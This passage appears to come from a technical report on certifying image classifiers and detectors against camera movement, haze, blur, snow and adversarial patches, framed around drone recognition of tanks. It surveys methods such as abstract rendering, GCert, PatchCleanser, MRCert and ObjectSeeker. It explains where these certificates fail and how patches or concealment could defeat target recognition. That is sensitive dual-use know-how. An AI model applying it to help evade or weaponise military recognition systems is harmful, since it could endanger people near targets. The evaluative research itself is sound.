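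Large scenes still have looser bounds. For a scene with pine trees and a camera movement of 10 metres, the darkest and brightest colours the bounds allowed for a pixel were 0.47 apart on average, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Sampling suggested a true distance of about 0.18. Increasing the number of pieces from 100 to 200 reduced the bound to 0.41 but raised the running time from 48 to 82 minutes, for pictures only 72 pixels wide.

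Ji and colleagues then connected abstract rendering to a network verifier. They moved a virtual camera in a full circle around each of three models, an aeroplane, a car and a truck, and divided each circle into 62,832 arcs of less than 0.006 degrees. A CIFAR-10 classifier labelled the images.

| Object | Sampling found only correct labels | Certified correct | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 96.0% of the circle | 74.5% | 19 hours |
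| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |

Because the researchers know which object they modelled, they can prove that the network's label is correct, as well as stable, across a range of viewing directions. They can also map the directions from which the label is harder to certify. The truck was easiest to certify from the front left, and the car and aeroplane from the side. A reviewer could use such a map to decide where a drone needs a second look or a human decision.

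For the truck, sampling found errors in about 28% of the pieces, and another 40% were neither certified nor shown to be wrong. The camera stayed at one height and one distance throughout. With a second set of models, stored in a neural network instead of blobs, the same classifier was certifiably correct on only 22.8% of the circle around the aeroplane, seen from a higher position.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes an accurate model of the real scene. If the model leaves out a side skirt or smooths over the gun barrel, the certificate does not apply to the real vehicle. Testers can check the model against new photographs, but that check is experimental and not part of the proof.

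### Turning turrets and hidden sides

A photograph of a tank's left side contains no information about its right side. DeepG and the homography method only move pixels already in the photograph, so they cannot cover the other side, whatever range of angles is used. If the drone flies around the tank, the certificate stops applying as soon as new surfaces come into view.

Self-obstruction is a problem even for small movements. From a slightly different position, the gun barrel hides a different part of the hull and uncovers what was behind it. Abstract rendering can handle this because its model includes surfaces that a single picture does not show. But someone must first photograph the vehicle from all sides, which may be impossible for an enemy's newest equipment. A scan of one tank also does not cover another with different armour, stowage or mud.

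The scans above describe rigid objects, but a crew can turn the turret while the hull stays still. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) comes closest to this case. Its method splits a picture into parts that move separately, such as two linked arms, where the second turns on its own joint and also moves with the end of the first. DeepG bounds each part, and a verifier then combines the parts into one picture, accounting for where one covers another.

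From directly above, a turret resembles one of these arms. A verifier could cut it out of the photograph and rotate it about the turret ring, but would still need an image of the hull and ground hidden beneath the turret and barrel. The simulations that Estornell and colleagues used provided that information. A flat cut-out doesn't work from the side, because different surfaces come into view as the turret turns.

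A 3D model with a movable turret would avoid this, and abstract rendering can in principle accept ranges for the scene as well as for the camera. But if the turret angle had to be divided as finely as the camera angle, covering a full circle of both would require 62,832 × 62,832, or about 3.9 billion, proofs. At the speed of the truck test, this would take roughly 115 years on the same hardware. Coarser pieces and more computers would reduce the time, but including gun elevation, distance and camera height would multiply it again.

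### Backgrounds and detectors

Turning a camera also brings new scenery into the picture. A method that starts from one photograph has to fill that area artificially, usually with black, though it can also repeat or mirror the edge of the picture. Durand and colleagues certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images for yaw of up to 2.5 degrees with black borders and 42% with mirrored ones. Neither result covers a real tree or second vehicle that enters the frame. Starting with a wider photograph and cropping it after the rotation would help with small angles.

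The background can change too, for example from sand to a road or a wood as a drone circles a tank. A scan can include the surroundings at one place, but the certificate then applies to the tank only in that place, so moving it to another field requires another proof.

A certificate for a detector should also cover location. When the camera moves, the correct bounding box moves with the target, so the certificate should require the predicted box to follow the target closely enough, not to stay the same. Ji and colleagues tested a simpler property, that the detector always produced at least one box with sufficient confidence, wherever that box was. They certified this on 42.4% of a 1-metre camera movement near the truck.

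Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues name detection as their next step. When a detector crops the picture before a second network classifies it, the proof would have to cover both networks together. A small error in the detector's box changes the crop, and a rotation certificate for the second network assumes the crop is correct.

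## Certificates for lighting, fog, rain and snow

Fog changes nearly every pixel value in a drone's photograph of a tank, even if the drone shoots from the same position and angle. A semantic certificate covers such changes across a range of a meaningful factor, such as scene brightness or fog density. Researchers must define which images belong to that range, and for haze and some kinds of blur they can use a formula. Snow and moving shadows have no simple formula, so they train a network to imitate these effects and certify over the images it generates.

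### Haze as a line of images

The haze formula used earlier becomes simpler to certify with s = 1 − t, the share of the scene's light that the haze blocks:

I′ = I + s × (A − I).

For a given photograph and haze brightness A, only s varies. Each pixel value changes linearly with s, so the image moves along a straight line from the clear photograph at s = 0 to uniform grey at s = 1. A verifier can treat the formula as an extra first layer of the network, with s as its only input, the 150,528 values of A − I as its weights, and the original image as the constants it adds.

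The two-neuron network from the norm-ball section shows the benefit. With A = 0.8, its inputs of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.6 + 0.2s and 0.2 + 0.6s. Neither sum inside the network goes below zero, so the margin is

(0.4 − 0.4s) − 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.8s) + 0.1 = 0.35 − 0.8s.

The answer is certified as long as the haze blocks less than 43.75% of the light. At 40%, the haze raises the second input by 0.24, which is more than the 0.175 limit on the radius of any L-infinity certificate for this network. The verifier must keep s in the formula to get this result, because interval bounds on the two inputs would give only −0.05.

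In a larger network, some neurons switch on or off as the haze thickens, which puts bends in the margin. But only one number varies, so a verifier can look for the bends along the line and check the straight pieces between them.

The range has to stop well before s = 1, where the haze turns every image of a vehicle into the same grey rectangle. If the haze brightness is also uncertain, the verifier can treat the added light, A × s, as a second parameter. Each pixel value is then multiplied by one number and increased by another, which is a change of contrast and brightness.

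The formula assumes equally dense haze in front of every pixel. This is reasonable for a drone looking straight down, because everything in the picture is about equally far away. From the ground, a distant tank has more fog in front of it than a nearby bush. The share of light that gets through falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. For such views, the verifier needs a distance for every pixel and must enclose the resulting curves between straight lines, as it does for rotation.

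In the field, the system has only the hazy picture, but the formula can also be solved for the clear one:

I = A + k × (I′ − A), where k = 1 / (1 − s).

The possible clear originals also lie on a straight line, so a verifier could check that they all have the same label as the hazy picture. This check is unreliable in thick haze because reconstructing the clear picture magnifies errors. If the haze blocks 80% of the light, an error of one brightness step in the hazy picture becomes an error of five steps in the reconstructed one.

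### Blur, and an infrared detector

The simplest kind of blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out that the width of the square is a whole number, so an image has only a short list of blurred versions. The tank image has 223, from a 2 by 2 square to one as wide as the picture. Running the network on all of them proves the result without any bounds.

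Real camera blur varies continuously with focus, vibration and the lens. Each pixel value in the blurred image is a weighted sum of the original image's fixed pixel values, so it depends linearly on the weights. If linear inequalities limit the weights, the blurred images form a flat-sided region called a polytope. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that its verifier can handle any set made up of polytopes.

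In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. The system uses infrared cameras and has to detect fires so distant that they look like single points. Its second network receives two successive frames, cropped to 25 by 25 pixels, and outputs a score for whether a fire has appeared in the later one.

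The researchers first asked whether a stronger fire could ever lower the score. They described the later frame as the background plus s times the fire's heat pattern, with s ranging from 1 to 2. As with haze, this adds one layer with one input. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 test cases in under five minutes each. It proved that the score never fell below its starting value in 1,134 cases (56%) and found a counterexample in the other 877. A lower score doesn't always mean a missed fire, because it may still be above the alarm threshold. But it is an unexpected fault in a heat detector, and ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss it.

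The blur test was harder. Small manufacturing differences make cameras of the same model spread a point of heat slightly differently. The manufacturer supplied a function describing this spread over 5 by 5 pixels, which it had checked against laboratory measurements. Verifiers could not process the function directly, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and connected that network to the detector. The combined network has four inputs: the fire's intensity, the width of the blur, and the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel. The proof had to show that the detector would raise the alarm for every combination of inputs in the permitted ranges.

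α,β-CROWN proved this in 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212, and left 1,251 unsettled after four hours each. A successful proof took more than two hours on average, for a detector with only about 92,000 weights. The proofs also depend on the imitation network. Its measured errors are smaller than the sensor's own noise, but Refaeli and colleagues have yet to verify it formally.

### Learning a weather set from examples

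As the sun moves, shadows change shape and metal shines in different places. A formula for these effects would need a full 3D description of the scene. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead use a generative network trained on pairs of pictures of the same scene before and after a change.

They first used software to apply 12 effects at full strength to CIFAR-10 photographs, including snow, frost, fog and several kinds of blur. They then trained two networks together. The encoder takes the original picture and the changed picture and summarises the difference as a code of about 500 numbers. The generator takes the original picture and the code, and is trained to reproduce the changed picture. Training also pushes the codes to form a round cloud, so that codes near its centre stand for common or mild changes.

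The perturbation set for a clear picture x consists of everything the generator g can produce from a limited range of codes:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : the L2 length of z is at most ε }.

The set of codes is an L2 ball, so the usual methods apply. Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing. They added Gaussian noise to the code instead of the pixels, generated a picture from each noisy code, and took the label the classifier gave most often. The radius formula from the norm-ball section then gives how far the code can move without changing that label.

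Half of the software-altered pictures had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. The best certified accuracy was 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and zero at 10.2. The zero is partly a result of the settings, because certifying a radius of 10.2 would have required all 10,000 noisy copies to receive the correct label.

A radius of 3.9 includes half of the altered pictures, but the share varies by effect. A radius of 5 includes all the pictures with motion blur but still none with snow, fog or frost. A supplier could truthfully say that the generator had learned snow and that 39.4% of images were certified, even though the certificate would not cover any snow.

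Wong and Kolter got better results without proofs. A network trained on the generator's worst pictures still classified 55.6% of images correctly when they attacked it at a radius of 10.2, compared with 17.8% for a network trained only on the original altered pictures.

They also measured how well the generator reproduced pictures it had not seen. On average, the closest picture in the learned set had an error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on values from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18/255. The certificate applies to the generated picture, which may differ from the picture it imitates by more than twice the largest norm-ball radius considered earlier.

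The lighting experiment used real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 different lights. The network had to label the material at every pixel, such as fabric or plastic, and labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting. With smoothing, 12.4% were certifiably correct over a radius that includes half of the lighting changes. These figures are low, but the experiment shows that researchers can learn a perturbation set from real changes if someone collects paired images.

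### Certifying a path through a generator

A deterministic proof requires tracking a range of codes through the generator and then the classifier, which is easiest when the codes lie on a line. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photograph of a head and its mirror image, and joined the two codes with a straight line. Codes along the line produce heads turned to angles in between.

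Each ReLU layer can bend the line, splitting it into more segments. The verifier, ApproxLine, limits their number by replacing groups of short segments with boxes that contain them. In the paper's small example, one layer turns four segments into six. A single box then replaces five of them, which together represent 60% of the original line. ApproxLine proves the correct label for the whole box but not for the remaining segment, so the network is guaranteed to be right on at least 60% of the line. Testing random points would give only an estimate.

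Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, criticise this way of choosing the line because it requires a picture at each end and the pictures in between may change in unintended ways. For example, a line between two views of a face may pass through a face of another gender.

GCert retrains the generator so that an effect grows gradually along one direction. For weather, the generator learns from two collections of images, such as sunny and rainy street scenes, which need not show the same places. A weight from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the effect. GCert was the first program to certify networks against weather filters of this kind.

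Yuan and colleagues applied it to a network that steers a car, using 500 dashboard-camera images of 256 by 128 pixels. The table shows how often the verifier proved that the steering decision stayed the same for every filter weight up to the one listed.

| Filter weight | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

These figures are much higher than those for learned sets on CIFAR-10, but the test was easier because the steering decision only had to stay the same, whether or not it was right, and only one number varied. Some of the failures may come from loose bounds rather than an actual change in steering.

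It is also unclear what a weight of 0.8 means on a road, because the weight does not correspond to visibility in metres or rainfall per hour. A reviewer therefore can't compare it with a weather report. Yuan and colleagues checked that rotations and other geometric changes behaved as intended, but they had no ground-truth images for checking the weather filters.

Generators are also hard for verifiers to handle because many end with an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel value in the valid range, and verifiers handle straight lines better than curves. Yuan and colleagues replaced these functions with ReLU pieces in some of their generators. The method in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) keeps the curves and starts with rough straight-line bounds. It then tightens the bounds only where they produce a false counterexample.

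### Certifying without the generator

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, identify a more serious weakness in placing a generator before the classifier. If the generator cannot produce some effect, the verifier never checks it, and the result may wrongly suggest that the classifier is immune to it. For example, if the generator never puts snow on the gun barrel, the verifier checks no pictures in which snow hides the barrel.

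The method divides the classifier into early layers, which turn a picture into features, and later layers, which turn the features into a label. It adds an encoding head that converts features into codes and can run exactly in reverse. The user chooses a range of codes, such as a line between the codes of two pictures of the same object. The verifier runs this range backwards through the head to get a range of features, then runs those features forwards through the later layers to check the label.

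The proof therefore skips the generator and the early layers, which makes it much faster for large images. The method uses the generator only to train the head and to draw any counterexample for a person to inspect.

The network under test is also used to help define the test, which is a concern. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers and the head together act like any other encoder. That is fair, but any other encoder can also miss variations. They acknowledge that no one can guarantee a range of codes contains every intended variation, so they measure how well it does. Their examples cover changes in pose and in features such as glasses and hair colour. A weather version would need pictures of the same vehicles in different weather.

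### Recognition in real snow

The best-known military figures on snow concern Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for using AI to find targets. Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. The system was already in use and, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, had located rocket launchers in Yemen and helped narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria.

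The report does not say how many pictures the comparison used or how well soldiers did in snow, so some of the drop may reflect harder pictures. The figures are also nearly three years old, and recognition software has improved since.

An army can check a certificate's weather model by photographing a few parked vehicles in clear weather and again in snow. If the perturbation set contains the real snow, certified accuracy for that set cannot be higher than accuracy on the snow pictures. Suppose a supplier certifies 70% of the clear pictures against snow, but the network recognises only 30% of the same vehicles when it snows. At least 40% of the vehicles were certified but misidentified, so the snow in their pictures must lie outside the supplier's set.

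The snow experiments in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* used road signs from the CURE-TSR dataset. They tested the training method described earlier under conditions that were absent from the classifier's training data. The thesis also has a chapter on certification with generators, but its certified results are for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, not for snowy signs.

### Can anyone specify "the same tank in snow"?

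Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) explain in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* why it is difficult to prove properties that depend on what an image shows. Proving that a car brakes at every stop sign would require describing all possible stop signs in terms of pixels. Anyone who could do that could write the detector directly, without machine learning. The same argument applies to proving that a network recognises every tank in every kind of snow.

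A narrower claim, about how haze dims a particular photograph, doesn't require a definition of a tank, because the photograph already shows one and a formula describes the dimming. Elbit's blur function is the most convincing example here, because its manufacturer had measured the effect in a laboratory. The resulting proof covers only the chosen pictures, one effect and a stated range, but each part of it has a clear meaning.

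Xie and colleagues propose a different solution, which uses a second network as part of the specification. The claim to be proved is then that the driving network brakes whenever the second network detects a stop sign. They recommend training the second network on different data, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply it. A defence ministry could keep such a network for detecting snow-covered vehicles. But the proof would only show that the two networks agree, so it could still hold if both missed the same tank.

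Learned weather sets have a similar weakness, because the generator is a network that may be wrong. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tried two ways of checking a generator. They asked five people to judge 100 generated digits, of which 96 were recognisable as intended. They also trained two generators in the same way on separate sets of digits, and both gave similar results for every classifier they tested.

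The generator's training data mattered more. Three classifiers trained on ordinary digits scored about 99% on images from a generator trained on similar digits, but about 93% when the generator had also been trained on rotated, slanted and shifted digits. Likewise, a generator trained on light snow in one country could make a network look more reliable than it would be in another country's winter.

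Real snow also changes a scene more than a filter does. It settles on flat surfaces, fills in the tracks, hides markings and changes the ground around the vehicle, and a crew may brush some of it off. A convincing learned set would need photographs of the same vehicles with and without snow, taken from the same positions over many days. As with 3D scans, these are much harder to get for an opponent's equipment.

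### Several factors and other sensors

Bad weather usually changes several things at once. Fog often comes with low light, and a drone in rain also shakes. GCert trains a separate generator for each kind of weather, so its rain and fog results don't cover rain and fog together, or fog combined with a tilted camera.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) combines rotations of up to 2 degrees with changes of 10% in contrast and 1% in brightness, on handwritten digits. It divides the rotation range into pieces and reuses parts of one proof in others, which made verification 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast. Each additional factor whose range must be divided still multiplies the number of pieces, as with a turning turret.

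In another test with the same method, digits were rotated by up to 40 degrees in either direction. The verifier proved 82.1% of the individual pieces of this range, but it certified only 15% of the digits over the whole range, because a single unproved piece prevents certification.

Thermal cameras need different formulas because they record heat. A tank with a warm engine can stand out at night, while a cold, wet one can be hard to tell from the ground. A certificate would need ranges for the temperatures of the vehicle and its surroundings, and for how much heat radiation the air absorbs. The wildfire project shows that verifiers can work with infrared pictures when someone has measured the sensor. But it covers the strength and blur of a tiny heat source, not rain or snow on a vehicle that fills much of the picture.

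Radar forms images from reflected radio waves, which pass through fog that blocks a camera's view. Wet ground, the angle of a metal plate and the movement of the aircraft can all change a radar image. A fog certificate for an ordinary camera covers none of these changes, so a weapon that uses both sensors would need a separate proof for its radar network and another for the step that combines the camera and radar outputs.

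## Certificates against patches and partial obstruction

A patch changes only part of the picture but can change that part completely, whereas fog changes almost every pixel by a limited amount. A crew might bolt a printed panel to the turret or park behind a bush, and in either case a block of pixels no longer shows the vehicle. A patch certificate is a proof that the model's answer stays the same whatever appears in that block.

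The patch perturbation set of an image contains every image that matches the original outside one region of bounded size. The region may lie anywhere, and its pixels may take any values. In the tank image, a square 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area and fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. With 256 brightness levels per color channel, the number of images in the set has about 7,400 digits.

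*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) describes this set as a special case of the L0 ball. An L0 ball of radius 3,072 contains all these images, but it also contains every image with the same number of changed values scattered across the picture. Robustness is much easier to prove when the changes have to lie together.

### Voting over small regions

Many early patch certificates relied on small receptive fields. A network feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. If every feature depends on only a small area, a patch can corrupt only some of the features, and the rest can outweigh them in the final prediction.

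Suppose a network classifies 224 overlapping vertical strips of the tank image, each 19 pixels wide, and each strip counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, all 50 switch from "tank" to "truck", which cuts the lead of "tank" over "truck" by 100 votes. If "tank" leads every rival by more than 100 votes on the clean image, no patch of that width can change the result.

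The drawback is that a strip 19 pixels wide shows very little of a tank. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) compared several such methods on ImageNet. The best of them classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and certified 26.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Ordinary networks at the time classified 80% to 90% of clean images correctly.

### Masking the picture twice

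PatchCleanser covers the patch instead of outvoting it. Because the patch's location is unknown, the program places black squares, called masks, in many positions and runs an ordinary network on each masked picture. For a 32-pixel patch, it uses 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, each 64 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

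The program then works as follows:

1. If the network gives the same answer under all 36 masks, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The certificate requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly, as "tank", under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch, some mask M covers it completely. With M in place, the attacked and clean pictures are identical, so the network outputs "tank" both under M alone and with any second mask added.

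This rules out a wrong answer at each step. Step 1 cannot return "truck", because the answer under M is "tank". If "truck" is a minority answer under some other mask, step 2 tries M as the second mask, which changes the answer to "tank", so "truck" fails the test. If "truck" is the majority answer, "tank" under M is a minority answer that passes the test, so the program returns "tank" before reaching step 3.

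Checking the condition takes 666 pictures, 36 with one mask and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two. There is no need to test all the possible patched pictures, whose number has 7,400 digits, because a mask over the patch makes its content irrelevant. The check doesn't examine the network's weights, so it works for any classifier. If the network misclassifies any of the 666 pictures, the check fails, but this doesn't prove that a successful patch exists.

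As with randomized smoothing, the certificate covers the whole procedure, not a single run of the network.

### Recovering the answer or raising an alarm

A defence can also aim only to detect the patch. It compares the network's answer on the unmasked picture with its answers under each of the 36 masks, and raises an alarm if any of them differs. If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under each mask on its own, no patch can change its answer without raising the alarm, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct answer.

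This condition is easier to meet because it involves no pairs of masks. Xiang and colleagues tested an alarm-only defence called Minority Reports with the same masks and a 2% patch. It certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, but at that setting it produced more errors and false alarms on clean images. When they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified about 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser.

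An attacker can trigger the alarm at will. This may be a safe failure if the weapon holds fire when in doubt, but it also lets a crew avoid recognition.

### Results on everyday photographs

In 2021, PatchCleanser's best network classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. That certified accuracy was more than double the previous best, and the defense lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Each image took 0.67 seconds on one graphics card. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image.

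*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% for the same type of network and a 2% patch. It uses a single round of masks, spaced so that at least six cover any patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

The paper's four theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this vote recovers the right label. Suppose six masks cover the patch and give "tank". An attacker who can change the other answers could leave a seventh as "tank" and turn the rest into "truck". "Tank" then appears seven times instead of six, so the program returns the majority answer, "truck". The proof therefore lacks a step needed to certify 75.5% as the accuracy for recovering the right label, though the figure may be a fair estimate of how often such a method can detect a patch.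 It is close to the best figure for alarms, which also depends only on single masks. The method may not save computing time either, since the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for these settings.

A drone's picture may contain a tank, an ambulance and several people. PatchDEMUX handles such pictures by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, such as whether a tank is present, and applying PatchCleanser to each decision. It can therefore bound how many classes a patch could hide and how many it could falsely add.

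Jacob and colleagues tightened these bounds by using the fact that one patch cannot be in two places at once. If a patch could hide the dog or the bicycle only from the bottom left of a picture, and the people only from the top, it could not hide all three classes, so at least one would still be recognized. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes, average precision was 85.3% on clean pictures and at least 44.9% under any patch covering 2% of the picture. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, the figures were 92.6% and 56.0%.

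### When a mask hides the evidence

Masking works only if the network can recognise an object with part of it missing. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example of this failing. It applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 pictures of German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A normally trained small network classified 97.9% of the clean signs correctly, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of them.

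Each of the four masks over the middle of the sign caused errors on 50% to 59% of pictures, compared with about 3% for a mask at the border. A 30 sign looks like a 50 or 80 sign when its digits are covered, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often. They did not change the defence or the proof. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved results on ordinary photographs by training on partly covered pictures, but the gain on road signs was much larger.

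| Network and training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy under attack because the networks misread so many masked signs. The attacks in the last two columns were digital and aimed at the undefended network, so an attack designed for the defence might lower accuracy further, but it could not bring it below the certified figure on these pictures.

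Vehicles can pose the same problem as speed limits. Suppose a marked ambulance and an unmarked truck look identical except for an emblem that one mask can cover. Under that mask the two images are the same, so the network gives the same output for both. The check can therefore succeed for at most one of them, even with mask-aware training.

Distant targets are harder still. The faint vehicle in the earlier example covered 40 by 20 pixels, so a 64-pixel mask hides it completely. A network that still outputs "tank" under that mask must be relying on the background. Jacob and colleagues suggest that small objects explain much of the gap between clean and certified results on MS-COCO. A reviewer could ask a supplier to report certified accuracy by target size, and be suspicious if it is high for the smallest targets.

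### Pictures that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's check compares the answers with the true label, so it works only on labelled test pictures. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual pictures in use. Certified accuracy instead estimates a lower limit on accuracy under attack by any single patch of the stated size. This limit depends on the same condition on where the pictures come from as the lower limit in the theorem of Mangal and colleagues.

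A system could run the check with the network's own answer in place of the true label, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that the check then fails when a patch has fooled the network. If a patch has changed the answer from "tank" to "truck", masking the patch brings back "tank", which doesn't match the network's answer. They tested *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, on 500 ImageNet pictures with 32-pixel patches, all of which had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% of them but could not certify any.

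MRCert, published in October 2026, can certify some attacked pictures. It applies the inference check for norm balls to patches. An attacked picture differs from the original in only one region, so another patch over that region could restore the original. If no patch can change the model's answer on the attacked picture, the original must therefore get the same answer.

The proof now has to allow for two patches, the existing one and a new one. MRCert first checks whether the network's answer stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, MRCert returns that answer, and certifies it if the answer also stays the same under every set of three masks. Otherwise, MRCert looks for a mask that may have removed a patch. The answer under this mask must stay the same when any two more masks are added, and MRCert certifies it if the answer also stays the same when any three are added.

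Zhou and colleagues prove that if the network gives the right answer for the clean picture under every combination of four masks, MRCert will return and certify that answer for the picture and for every version of it with one patch.

| ImageNet result | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures classified correctly | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Clean pictures classified correctly and certified | 57.8% | 39.5% |
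| The same, with every one-patch version also certified | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| Pictures that fooled the undefended network, then recovered and certified | 35.1% | 24.8% |

The last row comes from actual attacks on the 500 pictures, and the others come from the clean test set. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

MRCert still assumes that the picture is unaltered except for at most one patch of the stated size, and that the network labels the clean version correctly. Nobody can check either assumption from the picture alone. If the network would mistake the tank for a truck even without a patch, MRCert may certify "truck".

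### Patches against object detectors

A detector has to find the vehicle before a classifier can name it, and a patch can make the detector miss it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to this problem. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and masks each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked pictures.

Some of these masks hide the patch completely, wherever it is. If enough of the object remains visible on the other side of the line, the detector finds it. ObjectSeeker adds the boxes found this way to those from the unmasked picture and merges duplicates. It can run without being given the patch's size or shape, but the certificate still requires them, because nobody can prove that a detector resists a patch of unlimited size.

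Certified recall is the share of objects that the detector is guaranteed to find and label correctly. For the YOLOR detector, it depended strongly on where the patch could be. In the table, "far" means that the patch is more than a tenth of the picture's width and height away from the object.

| Patch position | PASCAL VOC, one 1% patch | PASCAL VOC, two 0.5% patches | MS-COCO, one 1% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
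| Far from the object | 58.9% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| Over it | 18.0% | 5.1% | 15.5% |

The two-patch test used only 200 pictures. The last row is the weakest, and it matters most for a vehicle whose crew can attach things to it. These figures count an object as found if a box covers even a tiny part of it. That may be enough to alert an operator, but a weapon that aims at the centre of the box needs the box to cover more of the object. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover a larger share of the object, certified recall for patches over the object fell sharply.

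ObjectSeeker's proof covers only attempts to hide an object. The method keeps every box that the detector finds in the unmasked picture, so if a patch on a barn roof makes the detector report a tank, ObjectSeeker keeps that false detection. This could be worse for people in the barn than if the detector had missed a real target.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two certified defences with nine uncertified ones on pictures of pedestrians. With one patch, the average precision of the detector YOLOv3 was 32.2% without a defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified, and 87.4% with NutNet, the best uncertified defence. ObjectSeeker's figure hardly changed with two patches. With three, NutNet still reached 82.1%, but Zheng and colleagues give no result for ObjectSeeker, explaining that the computation it needs grows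 exponentially with the number of patches.

On this evidence, an uncertified defence is the better choice for a buyer who cares only about known attacks. But the comparison used a patch designed to fool the detector, not the defence. When Zheng and colleagues designed patches against the defences, several uncertified defences failed, including SAC. PAD held up well but needed about 30 seconds per picture. A certificate rules out such failures within its stated limits, though the level it guarantees is much lower than the 69.2% measured here.

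### Size, shape, number and printing

A patch certificate sets a size limit in pixels, so whether it covers a physical panel depends on how large the panel appears in the picture. In the earlier example of a 7-metre tank that spans 150 pixels, a 32-pixel patch is a panel about 1.5 metres wide. If the software crops the picture so that the tank fills its width, the same panel is 48 pixels wide and covers 4.6% of the picture, so a certificate for 2% no longer applies. PatchCleanser's users can allow for this by assuming a larger patch, which hardly affects clean accuracy but reduces the number of certified pictures.

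Shape and number matter as well. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser against more flexible attackers on 500 ImageNet pictures.

| Patches the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% of the picture | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

The second row includes strips as thin as 1 by 224 pixels, which could represent a pole or a cable in front of the vehicle. Six mask shapes are enough to cover all these rectangles.

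Two patches are harder to certify than one patch of the same total area, and they take far more computation. The network has to be right under every combination of four masks, which is the same condition MRCert needs to guarantee certificates for attacked pictures. With 36 masks, the number of masked pictures rises from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two. Three patches would require about 2.4 million, and attackers using stickers could easily apply ten.

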